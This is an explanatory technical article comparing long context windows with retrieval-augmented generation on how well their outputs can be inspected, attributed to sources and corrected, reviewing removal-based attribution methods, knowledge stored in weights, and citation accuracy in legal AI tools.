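# Long Context Windows and External Retrieval Memory Compared on Oversight and Auditability

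## The two designs and three tests of an audit

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The facts in its answers come partly from its training and partly from text supplied with the question, such as a contract, a patient's notes or the history of a conversation. Developers have two main ways of supplying that text. They can give the model all of it at once, or they can keep it in an external store of documents or memory records and fetch a few passages when a question arrives, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Researchers have mostly compared the two on accuracy and cost. The choice also affects how well anyone can check afterwards what the system did and why, and whether they can correct it.

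A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights also hold knowledge that appears in neither the prompt nor the store. The context window is the text that the model can read at once when it produces its next output, and its size is measured in tokens. Instructions, documents, the question and the answer so far all have to fit inside it.

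Many organisations could now fit a whole working archive in a model's context window, so putting everything in the prompt is a practical option for them. In late October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a window of 1 million tokens for each of the company's four current Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

### One question through each design

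Suppose a property company holds 400 leases, letters and amendments, about 800,000 tokens in all. A manager asks an assistant when the lease on the Hull warehouse ends. The lease gives 2027. A later letter extends the term to 2031, but it refers to the warehouse only as "the premises".

In the long-context design, software joins the 400 documents end to end, adds the question and sends the lot to the model. The model works out a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. In the notation of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, slightly shortened, the model draws each token rᵢ of the response from

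p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where C is the context, Q is the question and r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the response so far. For an auditor the awkward part is C. All 400 documents stand in it together, and nothing in the procedure marks off the letter that mattered from the 399 documents that (perhaps) did not.

Reprocessing 800,000 tokens for every new token would be extremely slow, so the software stores the intermediate results for text the model has already read and reuses them. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" that the model computes for each token. Providers also reuse these results between requests that begin with the same text, and they pass on some of the saving. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 8 dollars per million tokens of ordinary input and 20 cents for cached input. OpenAI charges 10 dollars and 1 dollar for GPT-6 Astra. The cache amounts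 to a second copy of the documents' content, in a form that no person can read. Because the model uses earlier text to compute the entries for later text, a document can also leave traces in the entries for whatever came after it.

The retrieval design starts work before any question arrives. Software cuts the 400 documents into passages, usually with some overlap so that a sentence on the boundary survives whole. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, and an index stores the results. When the manager's question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q, and the software ranks each passage vector d by its closeness to q, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

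sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Many systems add a keyword score such as BM25, which counts matching words and gives some more weight than others. This helps with names and reference numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a typical set-up in *LaRA*, a benchmark built to compare the two designs. They used passages of 600 tokens with an overlap of 100, ranked them by embeddings and BM25 together, and kept the top five. The software pastes those five passages into the prompt above the question. The model then does exactly what it did before, but C is about 3,000 tokens instead of 800,000. A well-built system also writes a retrieval log, which records the passages it fetched for a given answer.

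A search for the Hull warehouse will probably find the lease but could easily miss the letter about "the premises". If it does, the model will wrongly answer 2027, and the passages in the log will support that answer.

The search may also return summaries instead of original text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, describe a family of retrievers that work from summaries. One of these, RAPTOR, groups passages, has a model summarise each group, and summarises the summaries, building a tree that the search can enter at any level. In such a system, the log may point to a paragraph that no one at the property company wrote.

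Retrieved text thus also ends up in the context window, so any problem a model has reading a prompt can occur in both designs. Both also run on the same weights, so in either design the model may answer from its training rather than from the text it is given. To limit this in their benchmarks, Li, Cao and colleagues removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without documents, and LaRA changed the characters' names in the novels it used. An auditor of a deployed system can't filter questions or alter documents in this way.

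Each design is more accurate on some questions and with some models. In LaRA, Li and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,326 cases. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, models scored 2.4 percentage points higher on average with the full text, but at 128,000 tokens they scored 3.68 points higher with retrieval. Most of retrieval's lead came from one weak model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, which did 38 points worse with the full text. Without it, retrieval led by only about 0.2 points. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did 7 to 10 points better with the full text even at 128,000 tokens. The full text led by more than 14 points on questions that required comparing different parts of a document. At 128,000 tokens, retrieval led by 22 points on questions that the document did not answer, where the right response was to decline.

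Those models are old now, but the choice between the two designs is still open. In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a router that picks one of the designs for each question, based on features such as the document's type, length and opening lines. An auditor of such a system must first find out which design the router picked. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, a 2024 comparison, found that the two designs gave highly similar answers to most questions and tended to make the same mistakes. Where that holds, ease of checking is a reasonable basis for choosing between them.

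### Summaries, notes and other derived records

A single question is easier to handle than the work of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as file search. Much current use involves agents, and an agent's context fills up as it works. Long before the window is full, the model may recall each token less accurately as more are added, a problem developers call context rot. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, describes three ways to keep the window small.

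Compaction replaces the older parts of a session with a shorter summary, usually written by the model. In He's demonstration, an agent read eight review articles on ageing research, about 329,000 tokens in total. Compaction then replaced everything up to that point with a summary of 2,783 tokens, less than one per cent of what the agent had read. According to the tutorial, such a summary keeps key decisions and facts but may lose exact wording or specific numbers, which would include the end date in a lease. A lighter method, tool-result clearing, removes the contents of old file reads but leaves a placeholder, so the agent still has a record of opening the file. The third method is memory, in which the agent writes notes to storage outside the window and reads them back later, possibly in another session after several weeks.

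People can at least read a summary like the one in He's tutorial. OpenAI's compaction interface instead returns an encrypted item that carries the state of the session forward, and the documentation describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer who saved the original messages can show what the agent once had in its context, but cannot compare those messages with what the model is now working from.

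Summaries, notes and plans of this sort are derived records, which an agent or some other program makes from earlier records. They may carry the content of those records after the originals are gone. Suppose an agent reads the Hull lease, misses the letter and writes "Hull lease ends 2027" in its notes. Even if the company then files the letter properly or deletes the lease, the note will still be there at the start of the next session. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide for developers of agents, warns that deleting a conversation does not fully remove the information if an extracted profile, a summary or a cache still contains it. Finding every such copy requires a provenance record, which states which earlier items each later item came from. Without one, somebody has to search for the copies by hand, and a paraphrase is hard to search for.

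The same guide describes a coding agent that keeps its current conversation in the window, reads a file of project instructions, searches code and documents by retrieval, and stores selected facts between sessions. Most current agents combine methods in this way, including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session begins with a system prompt that the user never sees (about 4,200 tokens in the documentation's example), followed by the opening portion of the agent's own notes from previous sessions. So a comparison of "long context" with "retrieval" usually compares two routes by which text can reach the same window, often within a single session, rather than two products.

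### What an auditor would want to do

Three tests follow from the reasons people have for auditing such a system at all.

The first test is whether a person or an automated monitor can inspect what was available to the system when it made a given decision. The second is whether they can attribute the decision to specific inputs. The third is whether they can correct or delete an item that turns out to be wrong or private, and be confident that the system will behave accordingly. A strict standard for deletion, called exact forgetting, requires the system to end up in the state it would have had if it had never received the item.

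Inspection, which establishes what the model had, is easy to confuse with attribution, which establishes what it used. A saved copy of the 800,000-token prompt proves that the letter extending the Hull lease was there, but not that it affected the answer. Nor does a retrieval log show what the model used, since the model may have ignored all five passages and answered from its weights. The log is easy to mistake for an explanation because it is short and the passages look relevant. Both records more or less pass the inspection test, but neither establishes attribution.

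Even for the first test, an auditor needs a record of the prompt in the form in which it reached the model. A list of the files a user attached is not enough, because software may have shortened them to fit. In an earlier benchmark that Li and colleagues examined for LaRA, documents longer than the window lost their middle portion before the model saw them. The missing text may well have contained the answer, so some apparent failures of long-context reading there may have been caused by truncation. For retrieval, the record must include the wording of each passage as the model received it, because a log of document numbers alone points to whatever the store contains now, which may have changed.

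*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution". Corroborative attribution identifies the inputs that support an output, whether or not they caused it. Contributive attribution identifies the inputs that caused the output. In both, a source s counts as an attribution for z, a piece of the answer, whenever a scoring function v(z, s) reaches some cutoff α. They differ in what v measures. A corroborative score measures whether s supports z, which an auditor can judge by comparing the two texts, without access to the model. A contributive score measures how the model's output would have differed without s.

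Worledge and colleagues had training data mainly in mind when they wrote about causes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues carried the idea over to the context window, where one can test it directly by ablation, that is, by removing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. For one source s the natural measure is the fall in the log-probability of the original response R:

log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

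A large fall means that the response depended on s. Measuring the fall requires at least one more run of the model for each source removed, so testing 400 documents this way requires at least 400 more runs.

The Hull case shows how the two kinds can disagree. If the model misreads the letter and answers 2029, a corroborative check finds no document that supports that date. A contributive method would still identify the letter as what the model misread, which somebody trying to repair the system needs to know. Conversely, suppose the manager asks whether business tenants usually have a right to renew, and the model answers from general legal knowledge in its weights. If a solicitor's letter in the archive happens to agree, it corroborates the answer without having contributed to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say context attribution should then assign the statement to no part of the context.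 A manager who sees the solicitor's letter cited under the answer cannot tell whether the model used it.

On the third test, removing the original document is simple in both designs. The company deletes the document and its index entry from an external store, or leaves the document out of the next long prompt. The hard part is removing the copies, which include cached computations, summaries, notes, and whatever the weights already held. This test also conflicts somewhat with the first. By default, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable models, for safety monitoring. A copy kept this way lets someone investigate a bad decision afterwards, but the data is not gone while the copy exists.

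### How long the record takes to read

Inspection also depends on whether anybody has time for it. A million tokens is about 750,000 words by the usual rule of thumb, which would take 50 hours to read once at 250 words a minute. Five 500-token passages come to about 1,900 words and take under eight minutes.

The number of words per token varies between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 750,000 words per million tokens for the company's earlier models but only about 555,000 for those that use its current tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. At the newer figure, the long prompt takes 37 hours to read and the five passages take between five and six minutes. With either figure the ratio is 400 to 1, and a manager can read all the retrieved passages before accepting an answer, but nobody will read the full archive to check one lease.

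The short list is quick to check, but it doesn't show what the search left out. In the example above, the manager reads five passages in a few minutes, finds 2027 in the lease, and is reasonably satisfied. The letter is not on the list, and nothing on the list suggests that it exists. To find it, the manager would have to search the store again in different words, or look at the passages that the software ranked sixth and below, if it kept them. The 800,000-token prompt does contain the letter, but a manager working from that record would in practice search it too, most likely for "Hull", and would miss the letter for the same reason that the retriever might.

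## Removal experiments: which parts of the input changed the answer

Suppose the assistant does take in the letter about "the premises" and answers that the Hull lease ends in 2031. To find out whether the letter produced that answer, an auditor can remove it and measure how the answer's probability changes. Most methods of contributive attribution build on this test. They apply to any text in the context window, so the same software works on an 800,000-token prompt and on ten retrieved passages. Retrieval only shortens the list of candidates, but this greatly reduces the computation needed and lets an auditor check for errors that would be impractical to look for in the full archive.

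### One item at a time, or every combination

Leave-one-out is the simplest version. The software removes one source from the context, puts the original answer after the question, and records the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. It reuses the original answer because a new one might be worded differently for reasons unrelated to the removed source. Since the whole answer is already known, a single pass through the model scores all of it. The source's score is the fall in log-probability described in the previous section. Scoring N sources takes N passes, plus one for the full context.

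As a hypothetical example, if the model gives "2031" a probability of 0.9 with the full archive and 0.02 without the letter, the letter scores log(0.9/0.02), or about 3.8. The lease on a shop in Leeds would score close to zero. A source scores below zero if removing it makes the answer more likely, as might happen with an old email that still gives 2027.

The auditor chooses how finely to divide the context and which part of the answer to test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences as their sources. To test one statement, their software keeps the earlier part of the answer in place and scores only the tokens of that statement. This can misleadingly show that removing a source had no effect. If the answer reads "The lease ends in 2031. That leaves five years", the second sentence follows from the first, so it stays likely even after the letter is removed.

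Leave-one-out has a weakness that matters in any real archive. If the company holds two copies of the letter, taking away either one leaves the other, the answer survives, and both copies score zero. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group of players, deals with this by testing each source against every possible selection of the others. As Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, set it out, the value of a source z is

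φ(z) = (1/N) Σ [v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)] / (N − 1 choose |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources, and v(S) measures how well the model does with only S in the prompt. The division gives each size of set the same total weight.

Let v be 1 if the answer survives and 0 if it doesn't. With two copies of the letter, whichever copy is added to the prompt first raises v to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of ½. Now suppose that there is one letter, and the model also needs a schedule that identifies "the premises" as the Hull warehouse. Whichever document is added second raises v to 1, so each again gets ½. Leave-one-out gives each copy 0 in the first case and each document 1 in the second. The Shapley value divides the credit more sensibly, but it doesn't show whether one document is enough or both are needed, which somebody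 deciding what to delete needs to know.

Exact Shapley values also require scoring every subset of the sources, and N sources have 2ᴺ subsets. That means 1,024 scores for ten passages and about 3 × 10²⁹ for a context of 98 sentences.

### ContextCite: random masks and a sparse fit

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes many sources at once and uses regression to estimate the effect of each one. In their main example, the model Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. The software randomly deletes sentences, each with a 50% chance, and records the probability that the model assigns to its original answer given the sentences that remain. It does this 32 times, with a new random selection each time.

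A straight-line fit suits probabilities badly, because they can't go below 0 or above 1. The software therefore converts each one to its logit, which can take any value:

g(v) = log[ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ]

It then looks for a constant b, and a weight wⱼ for each sentence, that make the following as small as possible:

Σ (g(v) − b − w·v)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first sum runs over the 32 masks, and w·v adds up the weights of the sentences that each mask keeps. A sentence's weight estimates how much including it raises the answer's logit, and ContextCite reports these weights as its scores.

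Thirty-two measurements are normally too few to determine 98 unknown weights. The second sum, a penalty known as LASSO, makes it possible by pushing most of the weights to exactly zero. This is reasonable only if few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked by removing sentences one at a time. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement at least twofold, and they usually found only a handful of relevant sentences, even in long contexts. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all the change in probability. The measured probabilities fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

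To judge such scores, the same team used two measures. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scoring sources together:

drop(k) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

A larger drop means that the sources a method selected matter more. When only one source is removed (k = 1), no method can beat leave-one-out, which by definition selects the source whose removal causes the largest drop.

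The linear datamodeling score (LDS) asks whether the scores predict the effect of arbitrary removals. The tester draws m new random masks, adds up the scores of the sources that each mask keeps, and compares these totals with the measured probabilities:

LDS = ρ( {f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)}, {τ·v₁, …, τ·vₘ} )

Here τ is the list of scores and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists put the masks in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

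Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions on a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). With 32 masks, it matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of wording. Later tests support this. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured an LDS between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite on the same datasets with LLaMA3-8B and two Qwen3 models, which means its scores do predict the effect of removing text.

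### Cheaper ways to the same scores

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the passes can run in parallel and the same passes can be used for every statement in the answer. Later methods reduce the computation in several ways.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) returns to leave-one-out and combines several ways to reduce the computation. The software can reuse the KV cache for the text before the removed sentence, which halves the work in theory and made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice. It can also remove whole paragraphs first, keep the few that matter, and test sentences only within those. Finally, it can substitute a small model from the same family for the large one, and measure how each removal changes the small model's probability of producing the large model's answer.

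The team checked the assumptions behind these shortcuts on HotpotQA, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the target. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter stand-in correlated with the target's at 0.94, and those from the 1-billion-parameter stand-in at 0.88. Together the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so attribution took about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer. The tests covered Wikipedia articles and full research papers, and the team repeated some of the tests with Qwen 2.5 72B.

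Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to do without new removals altogether. As a model produces a token, each of its attention heads spreads a set of weights over the earlier tokens, and these weights govern how much information the head takes from each. Averaging them over all heads gives a cheap score, but an unreliable one: in the ContextCite tests it came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and did badly on Phi-3-mini. The new method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

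score(s) = Σ θₕ Aₕ(s)

Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to source s while the model writes the answer, and θₕ is the learned coefficient. Training is done once per model and takes about 64,000 passes (2,000 examples with 32 removals each). After that, attributing a new answer takes less than half a pass. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with a substantial number of masks for every answer. It did nearly as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on examples of the task itself.

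It is less certain how far this carries over to other models. *Jevidence* (2026) adapted AT2 to models that choose among fixed options without writing a response, and found that AT2's top-ranked item was correct only 28 to 43 per cent of the time on four models with the Gemma architecture. During training, AT2 hides text by blocking attention to it. Some layers in the study's Qwen models use linear attention, which has no attention weights to block, so the hidden text would still influence the output.

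Bandit search also removes sentences from the input, but it chooses the removals better by using the results of earlier rounds. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) start with a rough probability distribution over the weight of each sentence. In each round, the software samples a set of weights from this distribution, builds a prompt from the sentences with positive weights, measures the probability of the answer, and updates the distribution. Runs therefore concentrate on sentences that look useful but still occasionally test uncertain ones.

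With 40 runs per answer on HotpotQA and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top sentence found this way lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values from samples, and 0.429 for ContextCite. The advantage shrank with more runs, and at 100 runs SHAP did slightly better on the top three and top five sentences. SHAP ranked above ContextCite here, but its estimator did worse than ContextCite in the original ContextCite tests. Pan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on their own server and the other methods through commercial interfaces. Neither ranking seems a safe basis for choosing between SHAP and ContextCite.

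TokenShapley avoids the exponential computation that Shapley values normally require by replacing the model with a simpler predictor. For each token in the context, Xiao and colleagues store a vector for the words that precede it. For a token in the answer, they look up the stored vectors closest to its own preceding words and check whether the same token came next. This nearest-neighbour predictor is simple enough for a program to calculate its Shapley values exactly. On QuoteSum, where people had marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley picked the marked passage more than 91 per cent of the time with each of the three models tested.

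Those values are exact for the stand-in predictor, though, and agreement with human labels is closer to a measure of corroborative attribution than of contributive attribution. When Trinh and colleagues tested how well TokenShapley's scores predicted the effect of removing text from the actual model's input, its LDS was between 0.11 and 0.58. An auditor who wants to know what caused an answer should probably not rely on TokenShapley.

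The newest result is mostly theoretical. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give each token a removal value between 0 (present) and 1 (removed). They calculate how the output begins to change as these values increase, along with some higher-order changes in random directions, and use the results to estimate every leave-one-out score. For an error of about ε, the number of evaluations grows as √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no method of this general type can do better. The guarantee requires the higher-order effects to shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability. Their measurements were consistent with this condition, but they tested it only on a small retrieval task with a 1-billion-parameter model.

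### The cost in each design

Leave-one-out needs one pass for each candidate it removes, so the length of the candidate list matters. The property company's archive has 800,000 tokens, or about 40,000 sentences at 20 tokens each. Testing every sentence takes about 40,000 passes, each over almost the whole archive, while testing ten retrieved passages takes ten. The table converts tokens into money at 8 dollars per million, the price of ordinary input to Claude Fable 5.2, only to give a sense of scale. It assumes passages of 500 tokens and ignores savings from the cache.

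| Candidates | Method | Passes | Tokens read | Cost at $8 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 sentences | Leave-one-out | 40,000 | 32 billion | $256,000 |
| 40,000 sentences | Documents first, then the sentences of the best four | 800 | 322 million | $2,580 |
| 40,000 sentences | ContextCite, 32 masks | 32 | 12.8 million | $102 |
| 10 passages | Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 2.6 million | $20 |
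| 10 passages | Leave-one-out | 10 | 45,000 | $0.36 |

The ContextCite row is the least certain. In theory, the number of masks needed should grow in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. Going from 98 sentences to 40,000 multiplies log d by about 2.3, so about 74 masks might be enough if no more sentences matter than before. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fit in Llama-3-8B's window of 8,192 tokens, about a hundredth of the archive, so extrapolating to 800,000 tokens is a guess.

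All the removal methods need the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. According to Pan and colleagues, many commercial interfaces supply token probabilities but some do not. AT2 and TokenShapley also need the model's internal values, so in practice only the provider can run them unless the model's weights are downloadable. A property company that rents its model may therefore be unable to run some of these tests, even if it has the budget.

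### Duplicated and interacting passages

The problem in the two-letter example gets worse with more copies of the letter. With five copies in the archive, leave-one-out gives each copy zero, and the Shapley value gives each one-fifth. ContextCite's result depends on how often a random mask removes all five, which is once in 32 masks on average. Without the LASSO penalty, and with the answer scored 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, each copy would get a fitted weight of 1/16, which the penalty might well reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear fit to break down in this situation.

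Sentences that support an answer only in combination cause a different problem. If an answer needs five sentences together, only one mask in 32 keeps them all, so the regression has very few examples in which the answer succeeds. Testing by document and then by sentence, as AttriBoT does, can miss duplicated content. If a document's content also appears elsewhere, the document scores near zero in the first round and the software never tests its sentences. The 0.97 correlation that supports this shortcut comes from HotpotQA, which mixes paragraphs from different Wikipedia pages and probably contains less repetition than a file of leases, drafts and forwarded emails.

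Retrieval makes duplicates more likely among the candidate passages, because the search selects passages that resemble the same question and these tend to resemble each other. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the assumption of independent documents unrealistic for this reason. Neighbouring passages also overlap, so a sentence they share can reach the prompt twice. If the Hull date is repeated this way, removing only one of the two passages doesn't change the answer.

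A short list of retrieved passages lets an auditor test combinations. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and removing each pair in turn costs a dollar or two. By comparison, the full archive's 400 documents form 79,800 pairs, and its 40,000 sentences form about 800 million. For 20 dollars, the auditor can score all 1,024 subsets of the ten passages and find the smallest set whose removal overturns the answer. That result is more useful than Shapley values calculated from the same runs, because it distinguishes passages that can replace each other from passages that support the answer only together. Being able to test combinations is the clearest advantage that removal experiments give to retrieval, but it applies only to what the search returned, so a document that never reached the prompt has no score.

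*MaxShapley* (2025) uses a different shortcut for overlapping sources. It uses a language model to split the answer into key points, then scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of the best scores for each point, so adding a source raises the value only if it supports some point better than the sources already in the set. This structure makes Shapley values easy to calculate. But the scores measure support, so the method divides credit among sources that agree with the answer, whether or not the model used them to write it.

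Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that says where John lives, where Charlie lives, and then which city "he" sometimes visits. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" means John. Randomly masking leases and letters would cause many such changes, because they are full of phrases like "the tenant" and "the said premises". The researchers suggest leaving a few masks out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict their results. This takes only a few more passes and measures how reliable the scores are for that particular answer, whereas a benchmark gives only an average.

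### Text the model already knows

A removal experiment deletes text from the prompt but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the model learned a deleted fact in training, it may still give the same answer. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage of software documentation that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of the pandas library. The passage supports the answer, but if the model already knows the fact, the passage scores close to zero.

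To measure the effect, Trinh and colleagues took 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and two collections of documents, and trained the models further on only one of the collections. For each question, they retrieved ten passages from each collection, had GPT-4o rate them for relevance, and kept the top three from each. GPT-4o then joined the six passages, in shuffled order, into one continuous document, with markers to track their origin. Each document therefore had three segments from the extra training material and three from the other collection.

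The three models were LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Without any context, the extra training raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent, so these two models had certainly learned from it. The "new" segments were new only in the sense that this training left them out. Both base models already scored well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and they may have seen some of the held-out material before.

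The team applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM, a method for long contexts, and judged them by four measures. The base-model context attribution score (BCS) tests whether the k top-ranked segments are enough for a correct answer, and whether the model needs them. It uses the model's accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the top k, and with everything except the top k:

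sufficiency = (accuracy with top k only − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

BCS = √(sufficiency × necessity)

Cross-model consistency (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the six segments before and after the extra training. It uses rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to agreement at the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC). The results below are for k = 3, and each cell lists the scores for LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in that order.

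| Method | CAC | BCS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 / 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.43 / 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.13 / 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.47 / 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.38 / 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.53 / 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.47 |

The CAC figures show less agreement than they appear to, because with the study's settings two unrelated rankings of six segments would agree at about 0.33 on average. So for Qwen3-8B, the AttriBoT and TracLLM rankings after the extra training were almost unrelated to those before it. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all work from the probability of the answer, also shifted downwards once the model had learned the material, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. If most removals now have hardly any effect, the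 order among them may be largely noise.

The BCS figures deserve less weight, at least for LLaMA3-8B. For three of the four methods, every sufficiency and necessity value on that model is a multiple of one-eighth. This would happen if the full context had raised the number of correct answers only very slightly, in which case the scores would depend on a few questions.

The fourth measure, source separation precision (SSP), tests whether the scores can be used to distinguish information in the context from knowledge in the model's weights. It covers only questions that the model could answer without context after the extra training but not before. None of the methods labels its sources this way, so Trinh and colleagues added rules. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment with at least one-sixth of the total score counted as a contribution from the context, and any other segment counted as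 something the model already knew. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depended on how well the model could produce the answer without context. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, and all the others were also close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so no method could usefully separate the two sources.

The one-sixth rule is crude enough that a method could correctly find the one segment that decides an answer and still score at chance. The rule would label that segment "context" and the other five "weights". Four of the six labels would be right if the segment was new and two if it came from the training material, which averages to one half. But the team also tried every possible cutoff on the two 8-billion-parameter models, and the results stayed close to 0.5. If training had reliably lowered the scores of familiar segments relative to new ones, some cutoff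 should have shown it.

Trinh and colleagues call the attributions unfaithful because they hold that a segment carrying the relevant knowledge should keep its score whether or not the model also has that knowledge in its weights. Under the definition that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, a passage should score lower once the model no longer needs it, so a change of ranking after training may be correct. On either view, a score near zero may mean that the source had nothing to do with the answer, or that it supported the answer but the model already knew the fact. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an auditor who treats low-scoring documents as irrelevant may discard evidence needed to check the answer.

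Scoring the answer again with no context helps somewhat to explain why a relevant source scored low. If the answer becomes very unlikely, the model needed something in the prompt, and the low score points to duplicates. This will usually happen with a private fact such as the end date of the Hull lease, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. If the answer stays likely, the model could produce it from its weights alone, as it might for the question about renewal rights.

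Retrieved passages can contain enough information to answer a question without the model having used them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for use by changing a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original fact had answered from its weights, and one that gave the altered fact had used the passages. They then measured how well various scores separated the two cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the context averaged 0.79, which they judged too inaccurate to act on. They think this comparison measures what the model knew, and that measuring what it used remains an open problem. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution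 in Large Language Models*, found that when the context and the weights could each supply the answer, models relied on the context 87.1 per cent of the time.

The results of Abbas and colleagues also raise a doubt about small stand-in models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims that came from the weights rose from 1.2 per cent in the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, to 13.3 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model. A small model that scores a large model's answer may therefore depend on a passage that the large model does not need, and AttriBoT would then wrongly report that the passage contributed to the answer.

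## Citation checks: whether the named source supports and produced the answer

Most people who check an AI system's answer can't run removal experiments. They don't have the token probabilities, and they may have only a few minutes. They do have the citation, a number or link after a sentence that names its source. Citations are much of the reason retrieval systems are known for being easy to audit, although a model can also cite from a long prompt if the software numbers its documents or lines.

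A citation fails as corroborative attribution if the source doesn't support the sentence, and as contributive attribution if the source had no part in producing the sentence.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Legal research tools are a useful baseline because lawyers depend on citations and publishers have made strong promises about their accuracy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that product, two from Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4 without retrieval. They publicly registered their 202 legal questions in advance, so they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Many were exam-style questions on general law, others concerned recent changes or particular courts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded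 every answer by hand. Another grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them 85 per cent of the time.

Their grading labels a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that doesn't support it, and counts both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. By that standard, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Because the rates combine false answers with bad citations, and the products have changed since 2024, the rates don't show how often a legal tool miscites today.

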